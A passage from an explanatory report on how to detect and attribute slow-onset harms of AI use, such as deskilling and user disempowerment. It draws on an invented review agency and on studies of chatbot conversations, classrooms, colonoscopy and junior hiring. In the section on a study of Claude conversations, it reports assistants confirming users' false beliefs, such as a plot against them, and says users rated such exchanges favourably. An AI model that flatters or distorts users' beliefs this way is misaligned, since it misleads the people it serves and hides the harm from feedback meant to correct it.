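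People's sense of what is normal also shifts. Fisheries scientists call this "shifting baselines". Each generation takes the fish stocks it first knew as the natural level and so underestimates the total loss. Suppose the agency's early-adopting offices have three managers in a row, each serving two years. The catch rate falls from 80% to 70% under the first, to 60% under the second, and to 50% under the third. With 50 planted errors a quarter, a manager who looks only at their own term has roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting the decline, and all three would miss it almost half the time. A single analysis of all 24 quarters would almost certainly detect the 30-point fall.

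*Who's in Charge?* raises a similar worry about individuals, who may gradually get used to an AI assistant and not notice the accumulating harms until they depend on it. In both cases, the remedy is to compare the present with a fixed starting record, because a slow change will always look small when compared with last year.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Researchers at Anthropic led that study, published in January 2026, with colleagues at ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The definition concerns what happens to people in a given situation, so losing a skill does not count by itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered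 in this sense. The agency's falling catch rate would count as disempowerment only if reviewers needed the lost skill to see the facts of an appeal or to act on their own values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could disempower the user. It compares this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. This could disempower the patient, but whether it does depends on how the doctor acts.

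The researchers took about 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, over one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and left about 110,000. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from none to severe on three kinds of distortion:

- Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. A typical case is an assistant that confirms a user's belief in a plot against them.
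- Severe potential for value judgment distortion, in which the user hands moral judgments to the AI, appeared in about 1 in 2,100.
- Severe potential for action distortion, in which the user hands over personal decisions, appeared in about 1 in 6,000.

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

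The study also looked for signs that potential distortion had become actual, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI had written. It found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actual action distortion in 0.018%, and no actual value judgment distortion. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

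The severe rates are less certain than they look, and the study warns against reading its figures as precise. To check the classifier, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of these 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. That is respectable agreement for a subjective task, but the classifier flags only one conversation in several thousand, so a sample of 50 is too small to show what share of its flags are correct. The screening step also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

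When users rated responses with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. This matters because developers use human preferences to train models. According to Anthropic's summary, the share was below average when users seemed to have acted on value judgments or advice in ways that didn't reflect their values. The result for value judgments is weak because the researchers never found a confirmed example to test that classifier on. Users who had adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

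### Why the flagged share rose

One week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The researchers therefore used conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps longer, and sampled about 564,000 from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual reality distortion reached about 1% in August and then partly declined.

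Sampling luck does not explain the change. The researchers had about 43,000 conversations for most months, and with that many, luck shifts a rate of 5% by only about 0.1 percentage points. They also applied the same classifier to every month, so the definition stayed the same. The change may reflect differences in who rated conversations, what they talked about, and how they and Claude behaved.

| Possible explanation | Data that would help test it |
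|---|---|
| Users moved towards riskier subjects | Rates within each subject |
| Different people began giving ratings | The same users' conversations over time, or a random monthly sample of all conversations |
| Users complained less often about failed tasks | Flagged conversations as a share of all conversations, rated or not |
| Users became more willing to reveal distress | Repeated surveys of the same users about their lives outside the chat |
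| Newer models answered differently | Old and new models' answers to the same saved prompts |
| Conversations became longer | Flag rates for conversations of equal length |

The study can partly test the first explanation. Riskier subjects took up a growing share of the sample, but the flagged share also rose within those subjects, so the shift in subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

The complaints explanation is plausible because more capable models fail less often, which would leave fewer complaints about failures in the sample. The share of positive ratings did rise, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. But if that rise came only from complaints disappearing, all from conversations the classifier would not have flagged, a little under a tenth of the original sample would have had to disappear. This would have raised a flagged share of 4.0% to only about 4.4%. The timing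 doesn't fit either, because most of the rise in approval came before April 2025 and the sharp rise in flags came around June. The people who give positive ratings may also have changed, which these figures cannot rule out.

The sharp rise came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so the models are an obvious possible cause. The researchers note that the increase took several months, whereas a direct effect of the release should have appeared at once. This is evidence against the models being the only cause, but a new model could also change its users' habits slowly, or attract different users. Signs of vulnerability among users also rose sharply. The researchers doubt that people's lives had become so much harder in a year, but they can't tell whether users had grown more open or whether more vulnerable people had begun giving ratings.

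The study found a change in rated conversations but could not determine its cause. A random sample of ordinary conversations from each month would have removed much of the ambiguity.

### Searching through many indicators

An investigator who doesn't know where a slow-onset harm will appear may track many indicators, which raises the risk of a false alarm. If the agency runs a 5% test on each of 20 unrelated indicators and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating a test every quarter until it gives a positive result also raises the risk. The simplest correction for testing many indicators is to divide the 5% among them, so that each of the 20 is tested at 0.25%. The agency would then need ten quarters instead of eight to detect the fall in its catch rate. It could avoid that delay by naming the catch rate as its main indicator in advance.

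Such a search can produce striking results. For each of 20 subjects, an appendix to *Who's in Charge?* correlates the subject's monthly share of rated conversations with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The results range from +0.92 for mental health to −0.94 for marketing. The aim was to find out whether users are drawn to disempowering conversations, and the positive correlations for the riskiest subjects are consistent with that. But each correlation uses only about 14 months, and any two quantities that both drift steadily will correlate strongly even if nothing connects them. Software development lost share over the year, which may be enough to explain its −0.92. A better test would be whether the months when a subject was unusually popular, relative to its trend, were also unusually risky.

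### Early-warning signals of a tipping point

A trend test can detect damage only after it has begun. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path to catastrophe ends at a critical threshold, and some ecologists and climate scientists have hoped to detect such thresholds in advance. They look for critical slowing down, the slower recovery from small disturbances expected of a system near a tipping point.

A simple model shows what this would look like in data. Suppose a fraction a of each disturbance remains after one time step, and new random shocks keep arriving. The correlation between one value and the next is then a, and the variance is proportional to 1 / (1 − a²). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, successive values resemble each other more and the variance roughly quadruples. In principle, an observer could notice both changes without understanding the system, which would be useful for something as complicated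 as a government.

The method can work in a laboratory. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) studied an apparatus in which heat can drive violent sound waves, and found no false warnings when the experimenters held the controls below the point of instability. Warnings came later when the controls changed faster, which is discouraging for monitoring rapid AI adoption.

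Early warning indicators perform much worse on field data. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten beehives in northern Italy. Five were infested with parasites and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Variance and correlation often rose before the collapses, but they also rose in healthy hives. A common score for such indicators is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsing hive looks worse than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings every 20 minutes. Correlation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did best, at 0.57 and 0.66, though ten hives are too few for precise scores.

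Even with an alarm threshold tuned on the same ten hives, average temperature set off an alarm in all five healthy ones. With daily averages, it also missed two of the five that collapsed. Every hive had a statistically detectable change point, usually around mid-October, so having one did not distinguish dying colonies from those settling down for winter. Temperature also sometimes stayed stable while a colony shrank. In computer simulations of a colony approaching a tipping point, the signals took about four years of data to become statistically significant.

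*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) measures the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. When it set two detection methods to catch 90% of real transitions in a simulation, the fraction of false alarms was 49% for one and 55% for the other. A regulator who acted on every alarm from either method would soon lose the authority to intervene.

Studying only past collapses can make warning signals seem more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) simulated systems that could collapse by chance, without drifting towards a tipping point. The records of those that did collapse showed the same rising indicators that people take as a warning. Someone who studied only institutions that had lost control to AI could make the same mistake, and would need to check how often the supposed warning appeared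 in institutions that had kept control.

For now, an agency or ministry would do better to directly measure the capacity it cares about. It is unlikely to have years of frequent measurements under steady conditions, and the bee study suggests that even having many readings may not help if they come from a proxy only loosely related to that capacity.

### Harms that incident reports and output tests miss

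Most organisations that monitor AI do not collect long records of this kind. They log incidents or test whether individual outputs are acceptable. Li and colleagues argue that this produces "trajectory neglect", an underestimation of harms that depend on a history of use. A slow-onset harm may not involve an event that someone can recognise and report to an incident database, or an answer that an output test would mark as wrong or forbidden. Li and colleagues compare this to social media, where every post in a feed may be permissible while the feed as a whole keeps showing someone a narrow range of views.

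The invented agency has the same problem. A yearly test of the AI system's drafts would find 3 errors in 100 every time, even as the reviewers let more of those errors through.

Li and colleagues object in particular to concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because no sampled output was unacceptable. Testing long conversations does not solve this if assessors grade only the final answer. Li and colleagues propose tests that vary how often a user repeats a request, the order in which the user reveals information, the time between sessions, and whether the system has a memory. Assessors would then check whether the system becomes more certain of something without new evidence, or brings up a user's weakness in an unrelated context. Simulated users are good enough for studying the system's behaviour, but a claim that people become more dependent needs evidence from people.

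This is a position paper, and it does not estimate how much harm current methods miss. Some of the evidence from Claude supports it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Most of the reality distortion patterns that *Who's in Charge?* identified escalated during the conversation. For value judgments and actions, stable patterns were more common. But the study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show what happened to a user over months.

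Li and colleagues consider the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They answer that the amount of evidence needed should depend on the product, so a tool for one isolated task needs less study than a permanent personal adviser. They also accept that tracking people's histories can become surveillance, and they ask for consent, minimal data and limited retention. Limited retention conflicts with detection, because investigators can't compare the present with deleted records. Keeping monthly totals instead of transcripts would reduce the conflict, but investigators couldn't later run an improved classifier on the old conversations.

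## Estimating AI's effect by comparing groups

By the end of year 4, the catch rate among the invented agency's early adopters has fallen from 80% to 60%. The best evidence of how much of that fall is due to the AI system comes from people who worked without it. The strength of that evidence depends on why they didn't have the system. It is strongest when a lottery decided who went without and usually weakest when people chose for themselves.

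### Randomised access

If the agency had chosen its sixty early adopters at random, both groups would have had similar proportions of offices with growing backlogs or tired staff, and they would also have been similar in ways nobody thought to record. A gap between the groups too large to be chance would then be an effect of the system. The agency would have to select whole offices rather than individual reviewers, because reviewers who work together pick up each other's habits. The comparison would still depend on offices keeping to their assignment, staff not leaving one group faster than the other, and the system having no effect on offices that lack it.

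In a trial at a Turkish high school, Bastani and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*) randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand students in all, to three ways of practising mathematics. Some students had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with books and notes alone, and 127% higher with the hint version. The students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and did not realise that they had done worse. Those who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

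Because of the random assignment, it is hard to attribute the lower exam scores to anything but the chatbot. But the trial covered only one school and four sessions, and each exam came straight after the practice. It is evidence that students learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had, so it applies more to the agency's new recruits than to reviewers with ten years' experience. It is also difficult to generalize from the trial to "the effect of AI", because the results for the hint version show that much of the harm came from a choice about how the chatbot should answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that guarded assistance, like the hint version, can prevent losses but has not yet produced better results than practice without AI.

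Other short trials have had mixed results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test people after AI assistance, cites experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had briefly used AI for mathematics and reading gave up sooner and did worse when they worked alone immediately afterwards. It also cites Shen and Tamkin, who found that programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. That trial had only 52 participants, according to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it, and detected neither a loss nor a gain in skill afterwards. None of these results establishes a lasting loss of skill.

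Even in an experiment, random assignment guards against existing differences between people only when the comparison is between the groups it created. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles and found that they used AI more when a request cost them less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. But people who find the puzzles hard have more reason to ask, so they might have done worse anyway. Comparing everyone offered low-cost help with everyone offered high-cost help would avoid this problem, as long as the cost was assigned at random. The study's model associates later skill more closely with how much people reasoned for themselves than with how often they asked for help, but people also chose how much to reason, so the same problem applies.

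### Difference-in-differences

The agency did not hold a lottery, but forty of its offices waited until year 5. This staggered adoption allows a weaker method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

(60 − 80) − (75 − 80) = −20 − (−5) = −15 points

On this estimate, the system had lowered the catch rate by 15 points by the end of year 4, and the rate would have fallen the other 5 points anyway. Later calculations, such as the attributable fraction, use the 15-point estimate, so its weaknesses carry over to them.

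One weakness is sampling error. If each of the four scores comes from 200 planted errors, the estimate has a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 27 points. Differences between offices would widen the interval.

The method also assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the system, the early adopters would have lost the same 5 points as the rest. The two groups need not be alike or start at the same level. But if growing backlogs would have made the early adopters lose another 6 points even without the system, the effect of AI is only 9 points. The agency can check whether the two groups moved together in the years before adoption. It can also look at something that backlogs would affect but the system would not, such as how long offices take to answer letters. Neither check is conclusive, since backlogs can start to grow after adoption and may affect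 letters less than reviews.

The comparison offices can also make the estimate too low. Suppose the agency announces in year 1 that every office will eventually get the system, and all 100 offices cut reviewer training because it no longer seems worth the money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of anticipatory disinvestment. The forty offices without AI are now worse partly because of AI. If 4 of their 5 lost points come from the training cut, reviewers would have lost only 1 point in a world without the system. AI's effect on the early adopters is then 19 points, but difference-in-differences still gives 15, because it subtracts the damage that both groups share.

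Fifteen points is a fair estimate of the effect of installing the system in an office when everyone expected automation, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of the whole plan to automate. Planting more errors would not fix this, because it would only make the same estimate more precise. To estimate the plan's effect, the agency would need a comparison with offices that the announcement did not reach, perhaps in another agency, or a separate estimate of the effect of the lost training.

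Once the remaining offices adopt the system, an analyst can make a different mistake. Suppose that over years 5 and 6 their catch rate falls from 75% to 65%, while the early adopters' rate falls from 60% to 50%. An analyst who uses the early adopters as the comparison group will subtract 10 from 10 and conclude that the system did no harm to the late adopters. This is wrong because the early adopters were still getting worse. Goodman-Bacon, in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021), showed that the standard regression for staggered adoption includes such comparisons in its average. Newer methods use only units that have not yet adopted as the comparison group, but from year 5 the agency has none unless it has deliberately held some offices back.

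### Young workers, AI and remote work

One of the most discussed estimates of AI's effect on jobs relies on the same reasoning. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

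Experienced workers show no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. That counts against explanations such as a general slump in demand for software, which should have hurt older programmers too. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so the data show no sign of widespread job losses.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have estimated a causal effect. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, the more exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so their later decline is more than a return to normal.

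The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is remote work, which may make young staff harder to supervise and train. AI and remote work affect largely the same jobs, such as software development and consulting, and both have little effect on jobs such as carpentry and cleaning. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) find a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings on the two kinds of exposure. They analyse 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyse each exposure separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in either predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analyse both together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and often cannot be distinguished from zero.

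The timing also suggests that remote work is at least part of the explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT existed. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask, which found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

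Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless report that their gap persists when they control for remote work. Both results can be correct, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young people have jobs in an occupation, while Lambert and Schindler measure how employers divide new hires between junior and senior people. AI exposure and remote work are also hard to separate because they correlate so strongly. Roughly 40% of the variation in one is independent of the other, and an analysis that includes both tends to overstate the effect of whichever is measured better. The AI measure may be inaccurate because it rates what models could do, not what firms use them for. Lambert and Schindler used simulations to test whether this could explain their result, and concluded that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate.

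Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that remote work would not explain why the decline affects young workers and is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. Their point about age is weak, because if remote work makes beginners harder to supervise, it would hurt young workers most. Their point about replacement is stronger, because a job can be easy to do from home whether AI replaces its tasks or complements them.

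Data on which firms adopted AI would help estimate its effect, though adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI adoption to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. The evidence so far shows that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but not that AI accounts for the full 19%.

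### Synthetic controls

If the agency had installed the system in every office on the same day, it would have had no offices left for comparison. It could instead have built a synthetic control, a weighted average of other agencies that matches its own record before adoption. Suppose two agencies without AI started with catch rates of 90% and 70%. Weighted equally, they average 80%, the same as the agency's starting rate. By the end of year 4, their rates have fallen to 86% and 64%, which average 75%, while the agency's rate has fallen to 60%. The estimated effect is again 15 points.

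It is easy to make a weighted average of other agencies match the agency on one number, so such a match proves little. The comparison becomes credible if the average followed the agency's ups and downs for years before it adopted AI, because the other agencies then probably respond to the same pressures. The investigator must still assume that they would have continued to do so, that nothing else happened to the agency alone, and that AI did not affect the others.

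To judge whether a 15-point gap is unusual, the investigator can pretend that each of the other agencies adopted the system and calculate its gap in the same way. If there are 19 others and the real adopter has the largest gap of the 20, the chance of that happening by luck alone is one in 20. With only five others, the chance is one in six. Comparison groups are likely to be small because few agencies run planted-error tests, and each year fewer of those agencies will be free of AI.

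### When use and outcome affect each other

A cohort study follows people over time, records how much each person uses AI, and compares heavy with light users. This design suits general-purpose chatbots because people choose when to start using them. The researcher has to assume that the study measured everything that influences both use and outcome. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a result of this kind from aviation. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted performance in a manual landing approach better than total experience did. Practice probably maintains the skill, but pilots who are good at manual flying may also choose to do more of it.

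The effects of AI companionship are even harder to estimate. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent than text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people.

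That last result attracted the most attention, but the random assignment does not support it. The researchers assigned each participant a kind of chatbot but let them decide how long to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also couldn't show whether four weeks of use made people lonelier than no use would have, because every group had a chatbot. Li and colleagues cite studies that found a short-term benefit, in which people felt less lonely right after using AI companions.

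The usual response to such confounding is to compare people who are equally lonely. This works if loneliness leads people to use AI but using AI doesn't make them lonelier. If each increases the other, the comparison leaves out part of the harm being studied.

To see the size of the problem, suppose 200 officials at the invented agency use the system for two years. In year 1, 100 officials chosen at random use it heavily and the other 100 use it lightly. A test then shows whose skill has slipped. In year 2, the officials choose for themselves, and three-quarters of those whose skill has slipped choose heavy use, compared with one-quarter of the others.

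| Use in year 1 (invented) | Skill after year 1 | Officials | Heavy use in year 2 | Light use in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Slipped | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Heavy | Kept | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Light | Slipped | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Light | Kept | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Each official's final catch rate is 80%, minus 20 points if their skill slipped and minus 10 points if they used the system heavily in year 2. If everyone had used it heavily in both years, 60% would have slipped and the average catch rate would be 80 − 12 − 10 = 58%. If everyone had used it lightly in both years, 20% would have slipped and the average would be 80 − 4 = 76%. The true effect of two years' heavy use is therefore a drop of 18 points.

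Comparing the 55 officials with two years of heavy use to the 65 with two years of light use gives an estimated effect of 25 points. This is too high because officials who had already got worse were more likely to choose heavy use. Comparing only officials with the same skill after year 1 gives 10 points, which is too low because it leaves out the skill officials lost to heavy use in the first year.

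Marginal structural models, which Robins, Hernán and Brumback explained in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (2000), solve this by weighting people instead of holding their skill fixed. Each official gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the choice they made in year 2, given their skill at the time. The 45 heavy users whose skill had slipped had a three-in-four chance of choosing heavy use, so they count as 60. The 10 whose skill had held had a one-in-four chance, so they count as 40. Together they represent the original 100 heavy users, as though all of them had been required to continue heavy use in year 2, and their weighted average is 58%. The same procedure gives 76% for the light users, and the difference is the correct 18 points.

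The weights correct only for what the agency has measured. If exhausted officials use the system more and also miss more errors, and nobody recorded exhaustion, the estimate will still be wrong. The method also needs some people who go against the general pattern. If only one of the 40 officials with intact skill had chosen heavy use, that person would have represented all 40. If loneliness and chatbot use influence each other from day to day, a survey every few months will miss most of the feedback.

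### Allowing for latency

All of these designs can miss a slow effect if researchers look too early. Suppose the agency ran a perfect lottery and the effect grew steadily to 15 points over four years. After six months, the effect would be a little under 2 points, and the agency would need about 7,000 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. After four years, it would need about 150 in each group. A six-month trial that found no significant effect would therefore not rule out a large effect later.

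A single average can also hide an effect's growth. If the effect is 3.75 points at the end of year 1 and rises by the same amount each year, the average over four years is 9.4, well below the 15 points reached by the end of year 4. Investigators should therefore report effects by time since adoption. If a harm takes two years to appear, they should also lag the exposure by comparing today's scores with AI use two years ago. Otherwise an office that adopted last month counts as exposed and makes the effect look smaller. The right lag is rarely known, so it is best to choose one in advance.

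Studies of skill also have to test people after the AI is taken away. In an illustrative model by Gan and Gan, staff with the best automated checker catch 99.3% of errors while it works and 21.5% when it first fails. Staff with a weaker checker catch 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it first fails, because the organisation has more reason to keep them in practice. The best field evidence is about colonoscopy.

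In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, began using AI to spot polyps on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, performed the examinations. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

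The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it uses the earlier rate to estimate what would have happened without it. This is a serious weakness because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either the doctors' own skills had declined by more than AI could make up for, or the new patients had fewer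 adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists another published objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, much the same proportion as the main measure. Advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but they are so rare that the result is compatible with a drop of nearly half. Replying to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and other letters, the Polish team described their work as a source of hypotheses. They also repeated a warning that randomised trials may overstate AI's benefit if doctors in the control group use AI on other days, because those doctors' unaided performance may have declined.

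The strongest null result comes from Norway, where Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases.

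This study is larger than the Polish one, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish decline. Everyone went through the phases in the same order and there was no separate control group, so the beginners' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some days when they were tested without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI, which would fit both results. Such a temporary loss would be a poor example of lasting deskilling, but it would still matter to a patient on a day when the AI is off.

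Gan and Gan propose a study that would avoid most of these problems. Teams would receive an AI checking tool in random order, and researchers would repeatedly plant errors and test people without the tool. Some randomly chosen teams would also get extra training. If the training prevented a decline in skill, lost practice would be the likely cause of that decline. The tests would have to be large or frequent because, with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of their skill measure is about 0.8, more than twice the expected loss of 0.37 per period in their example. The researchers would also have to finish most of their measurements before the last team received the tool.

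## Attributing society-wide change when no comparison group is left

At the end of year 6, all 100 offices of the invented agency use the AI system. Reviewers at the early adopters miss 50% of planted errors, but no office without AI is left for comparison. The agency has to use older records and assumptions to estimate what those reviewers would have missed without AI. A country in which everyone uses AI has the same problem, usually with worse records.

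### The attributable fraction

The attributable fraction is the share of the observed risk that would be absent under the counterfactual baseline:

attributable fraction = 1 − (counterfactual risk / observed risk)

The risk here is the chance that a reviewer misses a planted error. Reviewers missed 20% before the system arrived. If the early adopters, who miss 50% with AI, would still have missed 20% without it, the fraction is 1 − 20/50 = 0.60, so AI accounts for 60 of every 100 errors they miss.

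But the forty offices that had no AI until year 5 also got worse, going from missing 20% to missing 25% in four years. If the early adopters had declined at that pace for six years without AI, they would have missed 27.5%, and the fraction would be 1 − 27.5/50 = 0.45, though other assumptions give other values. The difference could decide a lawsuit, because the earlier value is above a half and 0.45 is below it.

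| Early adopters without AI (invented) | Errors missed at the end of year 6 | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| No decline | 20% | 0.60 |
| Decline at a fifth of the pace of the forty offices | 21.5% | 0.57 |
| Decline at the full pace for four years, then no more | 25% | 0.50 |
| Decline at the full pace for six years | 27.5% | 0.45 |
| Decline at the full pace for four years, then at twice the pace | 30% | 0.40 |

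The agency can check whether the background decline continued. The early adopters' catch rate fell by 10 points in their first two years with the system. If 2.5 of those points were background decline, the system caused the other 7.5. If the background decline continued and the system had the same effect on the late adopters, their catch rate should also have fallen by 10 points in their first two years with it, from 75% to 65%, and it did. The match is reassuring but not conclusive, since the background decline could have stopped just as the system became more harmful.

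Even a perfect estimate of the background decline would not determine AI's share, because AI may have caused the decline. If the training cut explains four-fifths of the decline in the forty offices, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have missed only 21.5% without the system or the plan to install it, and the fraction is 0.57. If growing backlogs unrelated to AI caused the whole decline, the fraction is 0.45.

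Old records could help separate these explanations. A training cut mainly affects people hired after it, while a backlog makes everyone rush. If only the new recruits in the forty offices got worse during the first four years, the training cut is the likelier cause. The agency can still make this comparison in year 6, but only if it kept each reviewer's results.

The attributable fraction also depends on which outcome is measured. Because the system makes fewer errors than human staff did, 1.5 errors per 100 drafts now get past reviewers, compared with 2 to 2.75 without AI. The attributable fraction for errors that reach claimants is therefore negative, which means AI has prevented harm on balance. The values of 0.60 and 0.45 apply only to drafts that contain an error.

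### How climate scientists manage with one planet

Climate scientists have no second Earth without human greenhouse gas emissions, so they run climate models with and without those emissions and compare both versions with the measured climate. They also look for patterns that differ between possible causes. Greenhouse gases and a brighter sun would both warm the ground and the lower atmosphere, but greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere above, whereas a brighter sun would warm it. Measurements show that the stratosphere has cooled, which counts against the sun as the main cause of the warming.

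Patterns can also help attribute changes to AI, but only if the rival explanation predicts a different pattern. In the dispute over junior hiring, the rival explanation is remote work, and it predicts nearly the same pattern as AI.

Detection and attribution of this kind work best for averages over large regions and long periods, but people suffer from particular floods and heatwaves. In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) asked who should pay for the damage from such events. He proposed applying the attributable fraction, which climate scientists call the fraction of attributable risk, to damaging weather. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, it accounts for two-thirds of that risk, and those who contributed to the warming would be liable for two-thirds of the harm.

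In 2004, Stott, Stone and Allen tried this on the 2003 European heatwave, which killed thousands of people. They concluded that emissions had at least doubled the risk of such a heatwave and more likely quadrupled it, according to Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004). Doubling gives a fraction of 0.50 and quadrupling gives 0.75.

*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) points out a weakness in this method. The method measures how much more likely an event became, but the damage often depends on how intense the event was. Suppose a regulator says an office of the invented agency has failed if its reviewers catch fewer than 60% of 200 planted errors. Reviewers who would normally catch 72.5% almost never score that badly by chance, while reviewers who normally catch 50% almost always do. With the same data and baseline,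 nearly all of the risk of failing is therefore attributable to AI, but only 45% of the missed errors are.

In the storyline approach, a climate scientist takes the weather pattern behind a storm as given and asks how much more rain fell because the air was warmer, without estimating probabilities. For one wrongly rejected appeal, the agency could take as given that the reviewer had ten minutes and a long queue, then ask whether the confident wording of the AI draft hid the mistake. That question is often easier to answer than how likely the whole situation was. But if the manager cut the review to ten minutes because of the AI system, taking the short review as given leaves out part of AI's effect.

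### From one company's emissions to damages

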